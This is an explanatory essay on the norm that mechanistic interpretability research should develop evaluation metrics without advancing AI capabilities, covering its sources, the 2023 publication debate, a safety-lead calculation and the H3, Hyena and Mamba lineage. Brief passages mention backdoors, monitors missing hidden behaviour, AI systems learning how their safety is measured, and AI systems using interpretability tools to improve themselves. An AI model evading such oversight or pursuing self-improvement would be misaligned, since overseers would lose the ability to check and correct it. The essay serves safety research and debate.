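# Norms for mechanistic interpretability research: avoiding capability advances while developing evaluation metrics

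## What the norm says and where it comes from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Developers design a training process that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs score well. Because they do not write the resulting computations by hand, they mostly do not know how the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

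Many people do mechanistic interpretability research for the sake of AI safety, and Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, treat that motive as one of the field's distinguishing features. But someone who learns how a network works may also see how to build a stronger or cheaper one. Some interpretability researchers therefore hold to the norm that their research should develop the metrics the field needs without advancing the capabilities of AI systems.

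### What interpretability researchers look at

In one example of this research, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned modular addition. This is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network used a Fourier transform, which expresses quantities as combinations of waves. In outline, it treats each number as an angle on a circle and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It can then use the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to get the angle of the sum from the angles of the two inputs. The wrapping needs no extra step, because a circle returns to its start. As Sharkey and colleagues remark, researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. Testing the network's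 answers would not have revealed it, since the ordinary method gives the same ones.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input. They change with the input, whereas the weights are set in training and then stay fixed. A feature is a single thing that the activations represent, such as the presence of a car in an image. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that a satisfying formal definition is still missing. A neuron (one position in the list of activations) does not always stand for one feature, and researchers have often found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows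 exponentially with *n*, so a network can give each of very many features its own direction, with some interference between them. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable operation, such as detecting a curve at a certain angle or continuing a repeated pattern in text.

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a given property from the activations, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Probes find correlations, so a property may be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

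A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, and they don't have to specify in advance which features to look for. To check the autoencoder's quality, they put the rewritten activations back into the original model and measure how much worse the model gets. Sharkey and colleagues cite a result in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 to that of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

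### The wording, and the survey behind it

The norm appears in section 8.2 of the review by Bereska and Gavves, under the heading of setting standards. They write that as the community grows, researchers must maintain "the norm of not advancing AI capabilities" while developing the metrics the field needs to progress. They also ask researchers to prioritise comprehensive tools for analysing the worst-case performance of AI systems. Their examples are finding and removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and checking whether an explanation is accurate enough to help produce inputs that fool the model.

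The two sentences contain a prohibition, a task and an order of priority. Bereska and Gavves do not define a capability advance there. They also do not say whether the prohibition covers intentions or effects, or what a researcher should do when a good metric would itself help to advance capabilities.

They cite *Toward Transparent AI* by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, for both the prohibition and the metrics. The survey's position on capabilities is more qualified. Räuker and colleagues write that progress in interpretability should ideally "neither decrease performance in general nor increase certain risky capabilities". They worry about decreases because competition will lead developers to choose an opaque model if an interpretable one does its tasks worse or costs more to run. They say interpretability work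 should not increase capabilities *if* that makes safety-related oversight more difficult.

Räuker and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Interpretability may be a by-product of greater general ability, as when a large language model can explain its reasoning only because it has become good at many other things. Or basic insight into models may lead to better models. They conclude that the field's main goal should be safety rather than capabilities, and that interpretability techniques should improve "without commensurate increases in capabilities", which leaves room for some increase.

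They argue strongly for benchmarks that measure whether a method helps people do something useful with a model, and they favour tests in which a human uses the method to find flaws that an adversary has planted. The weakest evaluation they describe is one where a researcher looks at an image that a method has produced for a neuron and concludes, without testing the idea, that the neuron detects dogs. They consider it somewhat better to test a prediction, for example that the neuron responds more to pictures with dogs than to pictures without. They also object to hand-picked successes and ask for tasks chosen at random or by an adversary. They think the most pressing change the field needs is to focus on tools that are useful to engineers, above all those who diagnose and debug networks.

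The citation is sound on evaluation metrics, and the need for them remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge, with different methods using incompatible metrics. The citation only partly supports the norm on capabilities. Bereska and Gavves turned a conditional ideal into an unconditional rule and left out the accompanying demand that interpretable models stay competitive. They also wrote of *maintaining* the norm, as though the field already observed it, but Räuker and colleagues were arguing for a goal.

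Some evidence suggests that only part of the field holds this norm. A review by Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists faster inference (running a trained model), better training procedures and more efficient architectures among the potential benefits of interpretability. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this review and the 2022 survey, although the review carries a notice that it may not reflect every author's views.

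### Differential progress and capability externalities

The idea behind the norm predates this literature. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The term "differential progress" came later and extends the idea from technology to progress of any kind.

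In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied the idea to individual research projects. They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They then imagine a researcher trying to improve on model A according to some safety metric. Models B and C both score higher than A, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C scores higher partly because it is more capable at everything. They call C's extra capability a capabilities externality and regard its effect on safety as mixed, since a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage.

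Truthfulness is one of their examples. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which clearly advances general capabilities, or by improving its honesty and calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right), which advances them much less.

A capability advance is a change that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train or run at the same level. Savings count because a developer can spend them on a bigger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire for researchers writing safety papers, and the completed copy in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) asks about efficiency, scalability and data compression as well as prediction, reasoning and planning. A capability externality is a capability advance that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety.

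Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both the safety gain and the effect on general capabilities, and improve the ratio between the two. They suggest that those who want to be more cautious avoid any effect on general capabilities. Suppose a new monitoring method makes hidden flaws far easier to find and happens to make training one per cent cheaper. The method would very likely improve the ratio, and Räuker and colleagues could also accept it, but it would break the rule as Bereska and Gavves worded it.

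### Four readings of "not advancing capabilities"

Even when the norm is treated as a flat rule, people who discuss it do not always mean the same thing by it.

- Do not aim at capability advances. Here the purpose of the work decides. This is the closest to what Räuker and colleagues ask for when they write about the field's principal goal.
- Do not cause capability advances. Effects count, whatever the purpose was. The stricter advice of Hendrycks and Mazeika belongs here, and so does the suggestion by Shovelain and McKernon (2023), in *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, that researchers move to safer sub-topics within interpretability.
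- Do not publish what could cause them. Under this reading a researcher may find out anything, and the duty begins when the result is ready to share. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, take up this question and argue that it has no general answer.
- Do not apply interpretability to make models better. This binds whoever builds and trains models, who may not be an interpretability researcher at all. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points nearly the other way: its authors would judge interpretability by what its explanations enable people to do, and they draw on a workshop that sought tangible advances in AI.

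A research project's effect can differ from its purpose. Suppose a team wants to catch language models that arrive at a true answer and then replace it with a false one. It builds a tool that reads the model's provisional answer after every layer. The tool works, and the team also reports in its paper that the last third of the layers doesn't change the answer on easy questions. Engineers at another company read the paper, let their own model stop early on easy questions, and get the same answers for less money.

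The team did not aim at a capability advance or improve any model, but it helped cause an advance. If a careful colleague could have foreseen the use, the team also published something it should have withheld. It would have complied on all four counts if it had not published the remark about the layers. The example is plausible, since Bereska and Gavves mention efficiency gains that researchers drew from the logit lens, a technique that works roughly like the team's tool.

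The ban on application can also prohibit work that advances no capability. A company that uses a probe to find and remove a racial bias in its hiring software has applied interpretability to make a model better, but the software is no more capable in general than before. Read strictly, the ban would rule this out, along with most of the debugging that Räuker and colleagues want the field to serve. The ban is consistent with their survey only if "better" means better at tasks in general.

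Of the four, the ban on causing capability advances best fits the wording of the 2024 review, because researchers can advance capabilities without meaning to. It is also the hardest to obey, since the advance may happen years later in someone else's laboratory.

### Why a metric pulls towards capability

The norm asks for metrics and forbids capability advances, and these two demands can conflict. Once a field has a metric, its members try to raise their scores, and they tend to do so in the easiest way, which is often to build a more capable model. Hendrycks and Mazeika show this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen before. Among ordinary image classifiers, scores on this safety task rise with accuracy, so a researcher could report progress in safety just by training a more accurate classifier. However, their plot also includes methods that improve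 detection without improving accuracy.

Räuker and colleagues use ImageNet, the image-classification test that drove a decade of progress in computer vision, to show how much a benchmark can do for a field. Hendrycks and Mazeika name accuracy on the same benchmark as something researchers should watch to detect capability externalities.

Model performance is the easiest number to raise partly because everyone already measures it, on tests that everyone accepts, while interpretability has no such tests. Researchers also have good reasons to measure it. A sparse autoencoder that ruins the model's performance has evidently missed something. The original model's performance is the ceiling in that case, so a better score brings the autoencoder closer to the model and makes no system more capable. Networks designed to be interpretable from the start have no such ceiling. Sharkey and colleagues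 note that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have not performed competitively, and the obvious response is to make such networks perform better. A researcher who makes them competitive has removed an obstacle to safer models. Improving them beyond that point is capability research, and the score alone doesn't show which kind of work produced it.

Bereska and Gavves warn, citing Goodhart's law, that researchers can over-optimise a proxy metric until it no longer tracks understanding. A capability externality is a different problem, because it can occur even when the metric is valid and the improvement is genuine. The risk depends largely on which tasks researchers choose to measure. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it considers critical if artificial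 general intelligence is to go well. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks. If a stronger model would pass a proxy task without any help from interpretability, gains in capability can raise the score as readily as gains in understanding.

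## Whether the norm is justified

Researchers who follow the norm sometimes give up work that would have helped safety, so they need a reason to accept it. Nearly all the reasons given are predictions about consequences, and most date from spring 2023. Soares (2023) described the worry in a short post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Shortly afterwards, Hobbhahn and Chan published *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* with opinions from five people in AI safety, including Soares, and readers continued the argument in the comments. The discussion was mostly about publication, but much of it also applies to choosing projects, because results cannot spread if nobody does the research that would find them.

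### Why interpretability might advance capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan start from the premise that people can improve a system more easily once they understand it. Successful interpretability research should therefore help people build better networks, much as progress in biology led to better medicine. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might accidentally make it more capable, or a finding might inspire someone else's design. Interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept knows sooner what to change.

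In 2023 there was only modest evidence for this argument. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves wrote that most capability advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, and they knew of only two capability papers motivated by interpretability research. Stephen Casper remarked that techniques for making networks more interpretable, such as dividing them into modules, usually made them worse at their tasks. But a commenter on Soares's post, relaying a point from a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, wrote that each experiment costs more as models grow, so developers may then look to interpretability for ideas.

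Some people would welcome capability advances from interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, counts the study of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words) as interpretability work and credits it with "numerous fundamental improvements". It calls for more methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. A supporter of the norm could accept this history and see it as a reason to avoid such methods. However, the essay defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis that also relied on intuition and loose experiments, so the example is better evidence about understanding in general than about mechanistic interpretability.

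Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, makes a stronger claim in his contributions to Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He thinks that people's ability to align a network and to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it, and that few deep insights help with alignment alone, so anyone who makes real progress on alignment will also make progress on capabilities. Bushnaq calls this "all one tech tree", after the diagrams in strategy games in which each invention unlocks later ones. He compares it to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into one branch for bombs and another for reactors. He thinks alignment requires researchers to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by hand in the programming language C. He expects that people who could do this would also find large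 improvements, because engineers arrived at today's architectures mostly by guesswork.

Others accept the correlation but still see differences between projects. Hobbhahn and Chan consider basic insights the riskiest, since they can lead to new architectures. They think detection methods such as probes carry less risk, and a paper that reports one more circuit carries very little. Neel Nanda, who also expects the two kinds of benefit to go together, asks which research directions "push much harder on capabilities than alignment". Bushnaq doubts that anyone could tell in advance, and expects that people would often know only years after publication. If he is right, the danger is real, but researchers can reliably follow a norm against causing capability advances only by avoiding deep insights altogether. He does not recommend that, and instead wants researchers to set up ways to collaborate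 confidentially before they need them.

Another argument is that capabilities researchers will get more out of an insight that both groups can read, because they far outnumber safety researchers and their work is easier. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, estimates that there are plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 safety researchers. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) suggests that capabilities work is easier because people lack clear measures of safety. Developers who learn that a network is modular can therefore use the discovery to lower running costs more easily than to oversee the network. James Payor, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, describes a cycle in which researchers understand networks a little better and someone then uses that knowledge to build a more complicated one.

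Another commenter used the same imbalance to argue the opposite, that with so few people in interpretability and so many in capabilities, publishing must be very good for relative progress. The number of researchers in each field cannot settle this. Suppose half of the 300 safety researchers use a new method and one in a thousand of the 100,000 capability researchers does. Then 150 people use it for safety and 100 for capabilities. The effect on relative progress depends on how useful the insight is to each group and how soon each would have found it anyway. A field as large as capabilities would probably find a profitable trick quickly without help.

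Soares guesses that interpretability research is not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he thinks that a field strong enough to change humanity's prospects would come across such insights before it reached its goal, so researchers would have to start working privately at some point. He supports interpretability research, wants the field to grow and concedes that secrecy would hinder its growth. He therefore argues for a norm that becomes stricter as the research succeeds, whereas Bereska and Gavves worded theirs as a rule for all times.

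It is hard to know when to tighten such a norm. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of findings to have most of the effect, whether good or bad. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about what a major one would do, and cannot withdraw a major one after publishing it. They also suggest that interpretability may have been harmless so far only because it was too far behind the best models to be useful. That possibility makes its good record weak evidence that a more successful field would also be harmless.

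NicholasKross (2023) concludes in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* that the chance of catastrophe will tend to rise if safety-minded researchers keep joining the field. The essay argues that understanding how a model works does not by itself let anyone steer it, while developers can use that understanding to make the model more powerful. This argument undervalues diagnosis, because a company that finds a hidden behaviour it cannot repair can still decide not to release the model.

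### Objections to the norm

A contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post who signs only as Richard thinks there are much bigger things to worry about. Richard considers it plainly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work, suspects that people object more out of a sense of duty than because of the likely effects, and distrusts new duty-based rules for decisions this complex. Soares agrees about the priorities and thinks people who want secrecy should first focus on direct capabilities work done in the open. These priorities are a good reason to spend little effort policing the norm, but they do not show that breaking it is harmless.

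Casper doubts that mechanistic interpretability is the right category to worry about. Basic research on any part of machine learning can lead to stronger systems, and kinds of interpretability research differ greatly in their risks. At the time, he thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was affecting the world far more. A rule for interpretability alone would cover a harmless paper describing another circuit but miss a risky study of why some training runs fail. A practical reason to have one anyway is that a research community can set rules only for its own members. But if Casper is right, the rule should probably describe what makes a result dangerous, whichever field it comes from.

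The commenters also disagreed about whether good intentions are enough. One argued that many people are already trying to get more out of the standard training method and few succeed, so a researcher who isn't trying is unlikely to do so by accident. Another answered that the physicists who studied nuclear fission had not been working on weapons. One compromise suggestion was that researchers should hold a result back if they have a specific suspicion about its use, but not merely because it might help someone some day. People could follow this rule, but it would miss uses that nobody foresees.

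Growth in interpretability might also draw talent away from capabilities. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne said that academics will publish regardless, and preferred that they publish on alignment or interpretability. The commenter expected them to drift towards topics that serve both purposes but still counted this as progress. Payor was less hopeful, because a field that seeks prestige among capability researchers will gain the most prestige from work that helps them. The benefit also depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. According to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability in June 2023. Those participants had presumably chosen safety already, so their move into interpretability took few people away from capabilities.

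A capability advance may be better or worse depending on where it comes from. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough on superposition that makes transformers more efficient and easier to interpret. That could be safer than the same efficiency gain from trial and error. However, they suspect that developers would soon modify the new design by trial and error until it was opaque again. A commenter added that someone can build a system from well-understood parts without understanding the whole.

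Nanda objects to the standard itself. He believes interpretability is crucial to alignment and that researchers are not yet good at it. He thinks the field must be large to improve, and must include many academics, some of whom will be excited about capabilities. Nobody can track the indirect effects of so much research. He concludes that "do no harm" is "an unrealistically high standard", and that people who try to meet it may end up doing nothing. He worries most about this effect on newcomers, since someone working on a first project without a mentor probably won't produce good research, let alone a capability advance.

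Yet Nanda keeps some restrictions. He asks whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models, and he thinks most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. He would also be sad to see a field where making models better brought high status. In effect, he gives up the duty not to cause capability advances but keeps something close to the duty not to aim at them. His objection is convincing against a rule that covers every distant consequence, but much less so against one that covers only the consequences an experienced colleague could foresee.

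### How publication changes the safety lead

A small calculation helps to separate these disagreements. The numbers in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real finding. Suppose that dangerous AI systems are 60 months away and that a method good enough to check them is 66 months away. The safety lead is the time between the arrival of the method and the arrival of the systems, so here it is 60 − 66 = −6 months. Publishing a finding brings the method forward by *a* months and the dangerous systems forward by *b* months. The new lead is

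(60 − *b*) − (66 − *a*) = −6 + (*a* − *b*),

so publication changes the lead by *a* − *b*.

A finding about how monitoring tools miss hidden behaviour might have *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. The method and the dangerous systems would then both arrive in month 58, and the lead would improve from −6 to 0. An account of how transformers store features that also shows how to build transformers more cheaply might have *a* = 3 and *b* = 9. The dangerous systems would then arrive in month 51 and the method in month 63, so the lead would worsen to −12. Both findings help safety research, but only the first is worth publishing by this measure.

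Hobbhahn and Chan think the risk of interpretability work, *b*, is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, *a*. If *b* = *ra*, where *r* is a fixed ratio, the change in the lead is *a*(1 − *r*).

| Ratio *r* | Change in lead from a minor finding (*a* = 2) | Change in lead from a major finding (*a* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 month | +10 months |
| 1.5 | −1 month | −10 months |

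Proportional risk does not justify the norm by itself, because a more useful finding has a larger effect on the lead but never one of the opposite sign. If *r* is below 1, the findings that advance capabilities the most also improve the lead the most, and if *r* is above 1, researchers should not publish even small findings. Sorting projects makes sense only if *r* varies between them, as Hobbhahn and Chan assume when they recommend different treatment for different work. According to Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, the company works on a similar assumption, treating no research area as safe to publish wholesale and weighing each release separately.

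Soares's argument depends on timing rather than proportion. Suppose that partial understanding of networks gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, and that full understanding later adds *a* = 20 and *b* = 5. Over both stages the lead grows by 10 months, but it first shrinks by 5. If dangerous systems arrive during that time, the later gain comes too late. The lead could shrink before it grows if developers can benefit from partial understanding while alignment needs nearly full understanding, as Bushnaq's high bar implies.

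The time governments have to prepare matters as well as the lead. A finding with *a* = *b* = 12 leaves the lead unchanged but shortens that time by a year.

In the 2023 debate, one commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that norms of this kind could change the speed of capability progress by roughly 10%. The commenter thought this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. In the example above, 10% faster progress would cover 60 months' worth in about 54.5 months, so *b* would be roughly 5.5 months. Under Soares's post, the commenter 1a3orn used a similar figure, imagining a world five years on in which interpretability tools had brought capabilities forward by six months but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. 1a3orn preferred this to a world with neither the tools nor the speed-up.

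The two guesses at *b* nearly agree, so the dispute is mainly about *a*. 1a3orn expects a large benefit because technology improves when thousands of people use it and tweak it, as happened with cars and programming libraries. Secrecy would then deprive the field of most of its progress. The loss would be smaller if interpretability depended on a few big insights. Another commenter accepted that publishing norms could substantially affect capabilities but expected them to affect interpretability substantially too, and judged the tradeoff bad overall. None of them showed how they had reached their figures, so these are only educated guesses about size.

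### What changes when AI systems do the research

Most people in the 2023 debate pictured human researchers reading papers and building models. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, but this change is recent. In about spring 2025, Lucius Bushnaq still reported that language models had not had a very large effect on his own work (*All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*).

An AI system can read every paper in the field, including the appendices, and test what it finds. Hobbhahn and Chan mentioned that future systems might read interpretability research, thinking partly of systems that learn how people measure their safety, but they ranked this problem well below capability externalities. Today the readers can include systems whose task is to make training cheaper. Such a system can follow up a passing remark about a model's redundant layers even if no engineer takes an interest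 in it. Obscurity therefore protects such results less than it did, which makes *b* larger for findings that human readers would have overlooked.

Automation can also make *b* smaller. If a developer's AI systems would have found the same trick within two months, publishing it brings capabilities forward by two months at most. The same limit applies to *a* if safety researchers have equally good systems and enough computing power to run them. The ratio of 100,000 people to 300 then matters less than how computing power is divided between capabilities and safety work.

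Whether *a* and *b* shrink equally depends on what AI systems do well. They can make rapid progress where a computer can score each attempt, such as on training costs and benchmark results, but understanding is harder to score. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* described this imbalance when people did most of the work. It probably matters more for an automated researcher that can run thousands of scored trials without human judgment. Unless interpretability acquires good tests of its own, automation is likely to raise *b* relative to *a*, which is a reason to take the norm's requirement to develop metrics as seriously as its prohibition on advancing capabilities.

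Trial and error still takes computing power, no matter how many ideas AI systems supply. A developer with more ideas than it can test will value any insight into which ones to drop. The commenters' worry that expensive experiments will push developers towards interpretability therefore seems better founded now than when they raised it.

AI systems might also use interpretability tools to improve themselves, a concern raised in the title of *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warned that anyone who could rewrite GPT-4 as readable, modular code could then optimise it in many ways and perhaps start a cycle of self-improvement. It considered this especially dangerous if the rewriting were automated. But the same post quotes Olah's view that interpretability "may need to rely on AI automation"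 if current approaches prove insufficient.

The reassurance for newcomers also needs revision. Nanda assumed that beginners without a mentor would do the work themselves, and probably not very well. Beginners who direct capable AI systems may get results they cannot assess. Most of their projects will still be harmless, but inexperience is now weaker evidence of that, and it makes a dangerous result harder to recognise.

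Automated research also makes interpretability more valuable. People will want to check the systems that do the research, and a model's internals give them evidence that does not depend on what the model reports about itself. This is a reason not to respond to automation by restricting all interpretability research. It would make more sense to assess risky results before they are published, because researchers can no longer count on others being slow to use what they read.

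## What interpretability has contributed to capabilities so far

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their 2023 post partly because of worry about a paper that introduced H3, a language-model design, as Chan later recalled. H3 is still the best-documented case of a capability advance that drew on mechanistic interpretability, and enough time has passed to see what became of it.

### Induction heads

The finding behind H3 concerns attention heads, the parallel units in a transformer that move information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a model reads

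Dr · Okafor · arrived · late · . · Dr

and has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers work together. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Okafor" now also records that "Dr" came before. The second, the induction head, starts from the final "Dr", looks for a position that records "Dr" as its predecessor, finds "Okafor" and makes that token more likely. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

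Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. The paper measured this ability by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, and most in-context learning appeared in the same phase. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning shifted with them. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For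 large models the paper had only correlations, and it called its evidence preliminary and indirect.

Later work supports the hypothesis in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

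Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave safety as their reason for the research. They noted that in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long input. Any capability advance from their work would therefore be a capability externality.

### H3: a layer built to pass two recall tests

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. A state-space model avoids this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, the state. At each step it computes

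*x*ₜ = *Ax*ₜ₋₁ + *Bu*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *Du*ₜ,

where *u*ₜ is the new input, *x*ₜ the state, *y*ₜ the output, and *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are matrices learned in training. By 2022 such models did well on audio but lagged behind transformers on language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested small models on two artificial tasks to find out which abilities state-space models lacked. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The existing state-space models failed often, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence.

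They designed the H3 layer to supply both. Like attention, it computes three signals from the input, called *Q*, *K* and *V*, and it combines them as

*Q* ⊙ Diag(Shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and Shift and Diag are two simple state-space models. Suppose the sequence contains "a 3" and ends with "a". Shift delays its input by a step, so the layer still has "a" available when it reads "3". The inner multiplication lets "3" through because "a" came just before it. Diag then holds "3" for the rest of the sequence, and the outer multiplication releases it when "a" appears again.

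Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and reported their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
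|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point of perplexity. With 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. At 1.3 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second, 2.4 times a transformer's 520.

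The H3 layer contributes less to the hybrid's gain than it first seems. Gated State Spaces did badly on both tests, but with two attention layers it also beat the transformer and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Test scores also don't track perplexity closely. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tests but modelled real text worse. The best evidence that the tests are useful comes from the comparison without attention, where H3 improved on its predecessors by at least three points.

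### Hyena and the cost of long inputs

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. Their design alternates long convolutions, which mix information across the whole sequence, with multiplications that depend on the input. They cited Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads as part of their evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity on language, which made a replacement that needs less compute seem possible. They also drew on that work for their tests, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the recall task harder with larger vocabularies and longer sequences, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic.

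With *n* tokens, attention makes on the order of *n*² comparisons. H3 and Hyena compute their convolutions with the fast Fourier transform, which takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, *n*² is about 67 million and *n* log₂ *n* is about 106,000, a ratio of 630. The ratio grows to 4,096 at 65,536 tokens.

The real savings are much smaller, because each step takes a different amount of time and graphics chips run attention very efficiently. Poli and colleagues compared the speed of a Hyena layer with that of FlashAttention, a highly optimised implementation of attention. The Hyena layer was twice as fast at 8,192 tokens and 100 times as fast at about 64,000, but slower below roughly 4,000.

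On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 after 15 billion tokens, against 9.1 for a transformer of the same size. It used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations instead of 4.77 × 10¹⁹, about 18% fewer, which Poli and colleagues rounded to 20%. Their smaller model saved almost no computation. On the recall task, Hyena stayed at 97% accuracy with sequences of 131,000 tokens, where the other attention-free models they tested failed almost completely. They also reported that the models' ranking on the artificial tasks matched their ranking on the Pile, so a designer could screen ideas with small experiments before running a large one.

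Both designs were still poor at recall in ordinary language. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 models and found that such designs trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Failures to recall earlier text explained 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters recalled better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion. Adding a little attention, only where the input needed it, closed more than 97% of the gap.

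### Descendants in the models of 2025 and 2026

H3's most influential successor was Mamba. Gu and Dao (2023) described the H3 architecture as the basis of the best-known state-space designs, and they built Mamba's block by merging H3's block with another standard component. Tri Dao worked on all three designs. Mamba's main novelty is selection, which means that the current token determines how much the model writes into its state and how much it forgets. Gu and Dao motivated selection with an induction task and a copying task. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task perfectly at a million tokens. On language, they found that a Mamba model of about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

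The Mamba paper also rejected part of the reasoning behind H3 and Hyena, arguing that multiplying signals at one position cannot help a model handle varying distances between tokens. In its copying task, H3 scored 57% and Hyena 30%. Putting a selective layer inside the H3 block raised the score to 99.7%, and a selective layer without the multiplication still reached 97%. Mamba kept much of H3's block and a test from the same source, but it replaced H3's layer with a selective one, which was the change that mattered most.

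Mamba-2, the next version, is now part of several commercial models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the layer counts for NVIDIA's Nemotron-H family. The 8-billion-parameter model has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, and the 56-billion-parameter model has 54 and 10. NVIDIA still labels a Nemotron 3.5 model with the same architecture tag.

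A related family builds on linear attention, a 2020 method that also compresses the past into a fixed-size state. One member, Gated DeltaNet, corrects what the state already holds for a given key instead of adding to it. Its inventors presented it as an improvement on Mamba-2, so it draws on both families. The Chinese company Moonshot developed a variant called Kimi Delta Attention.

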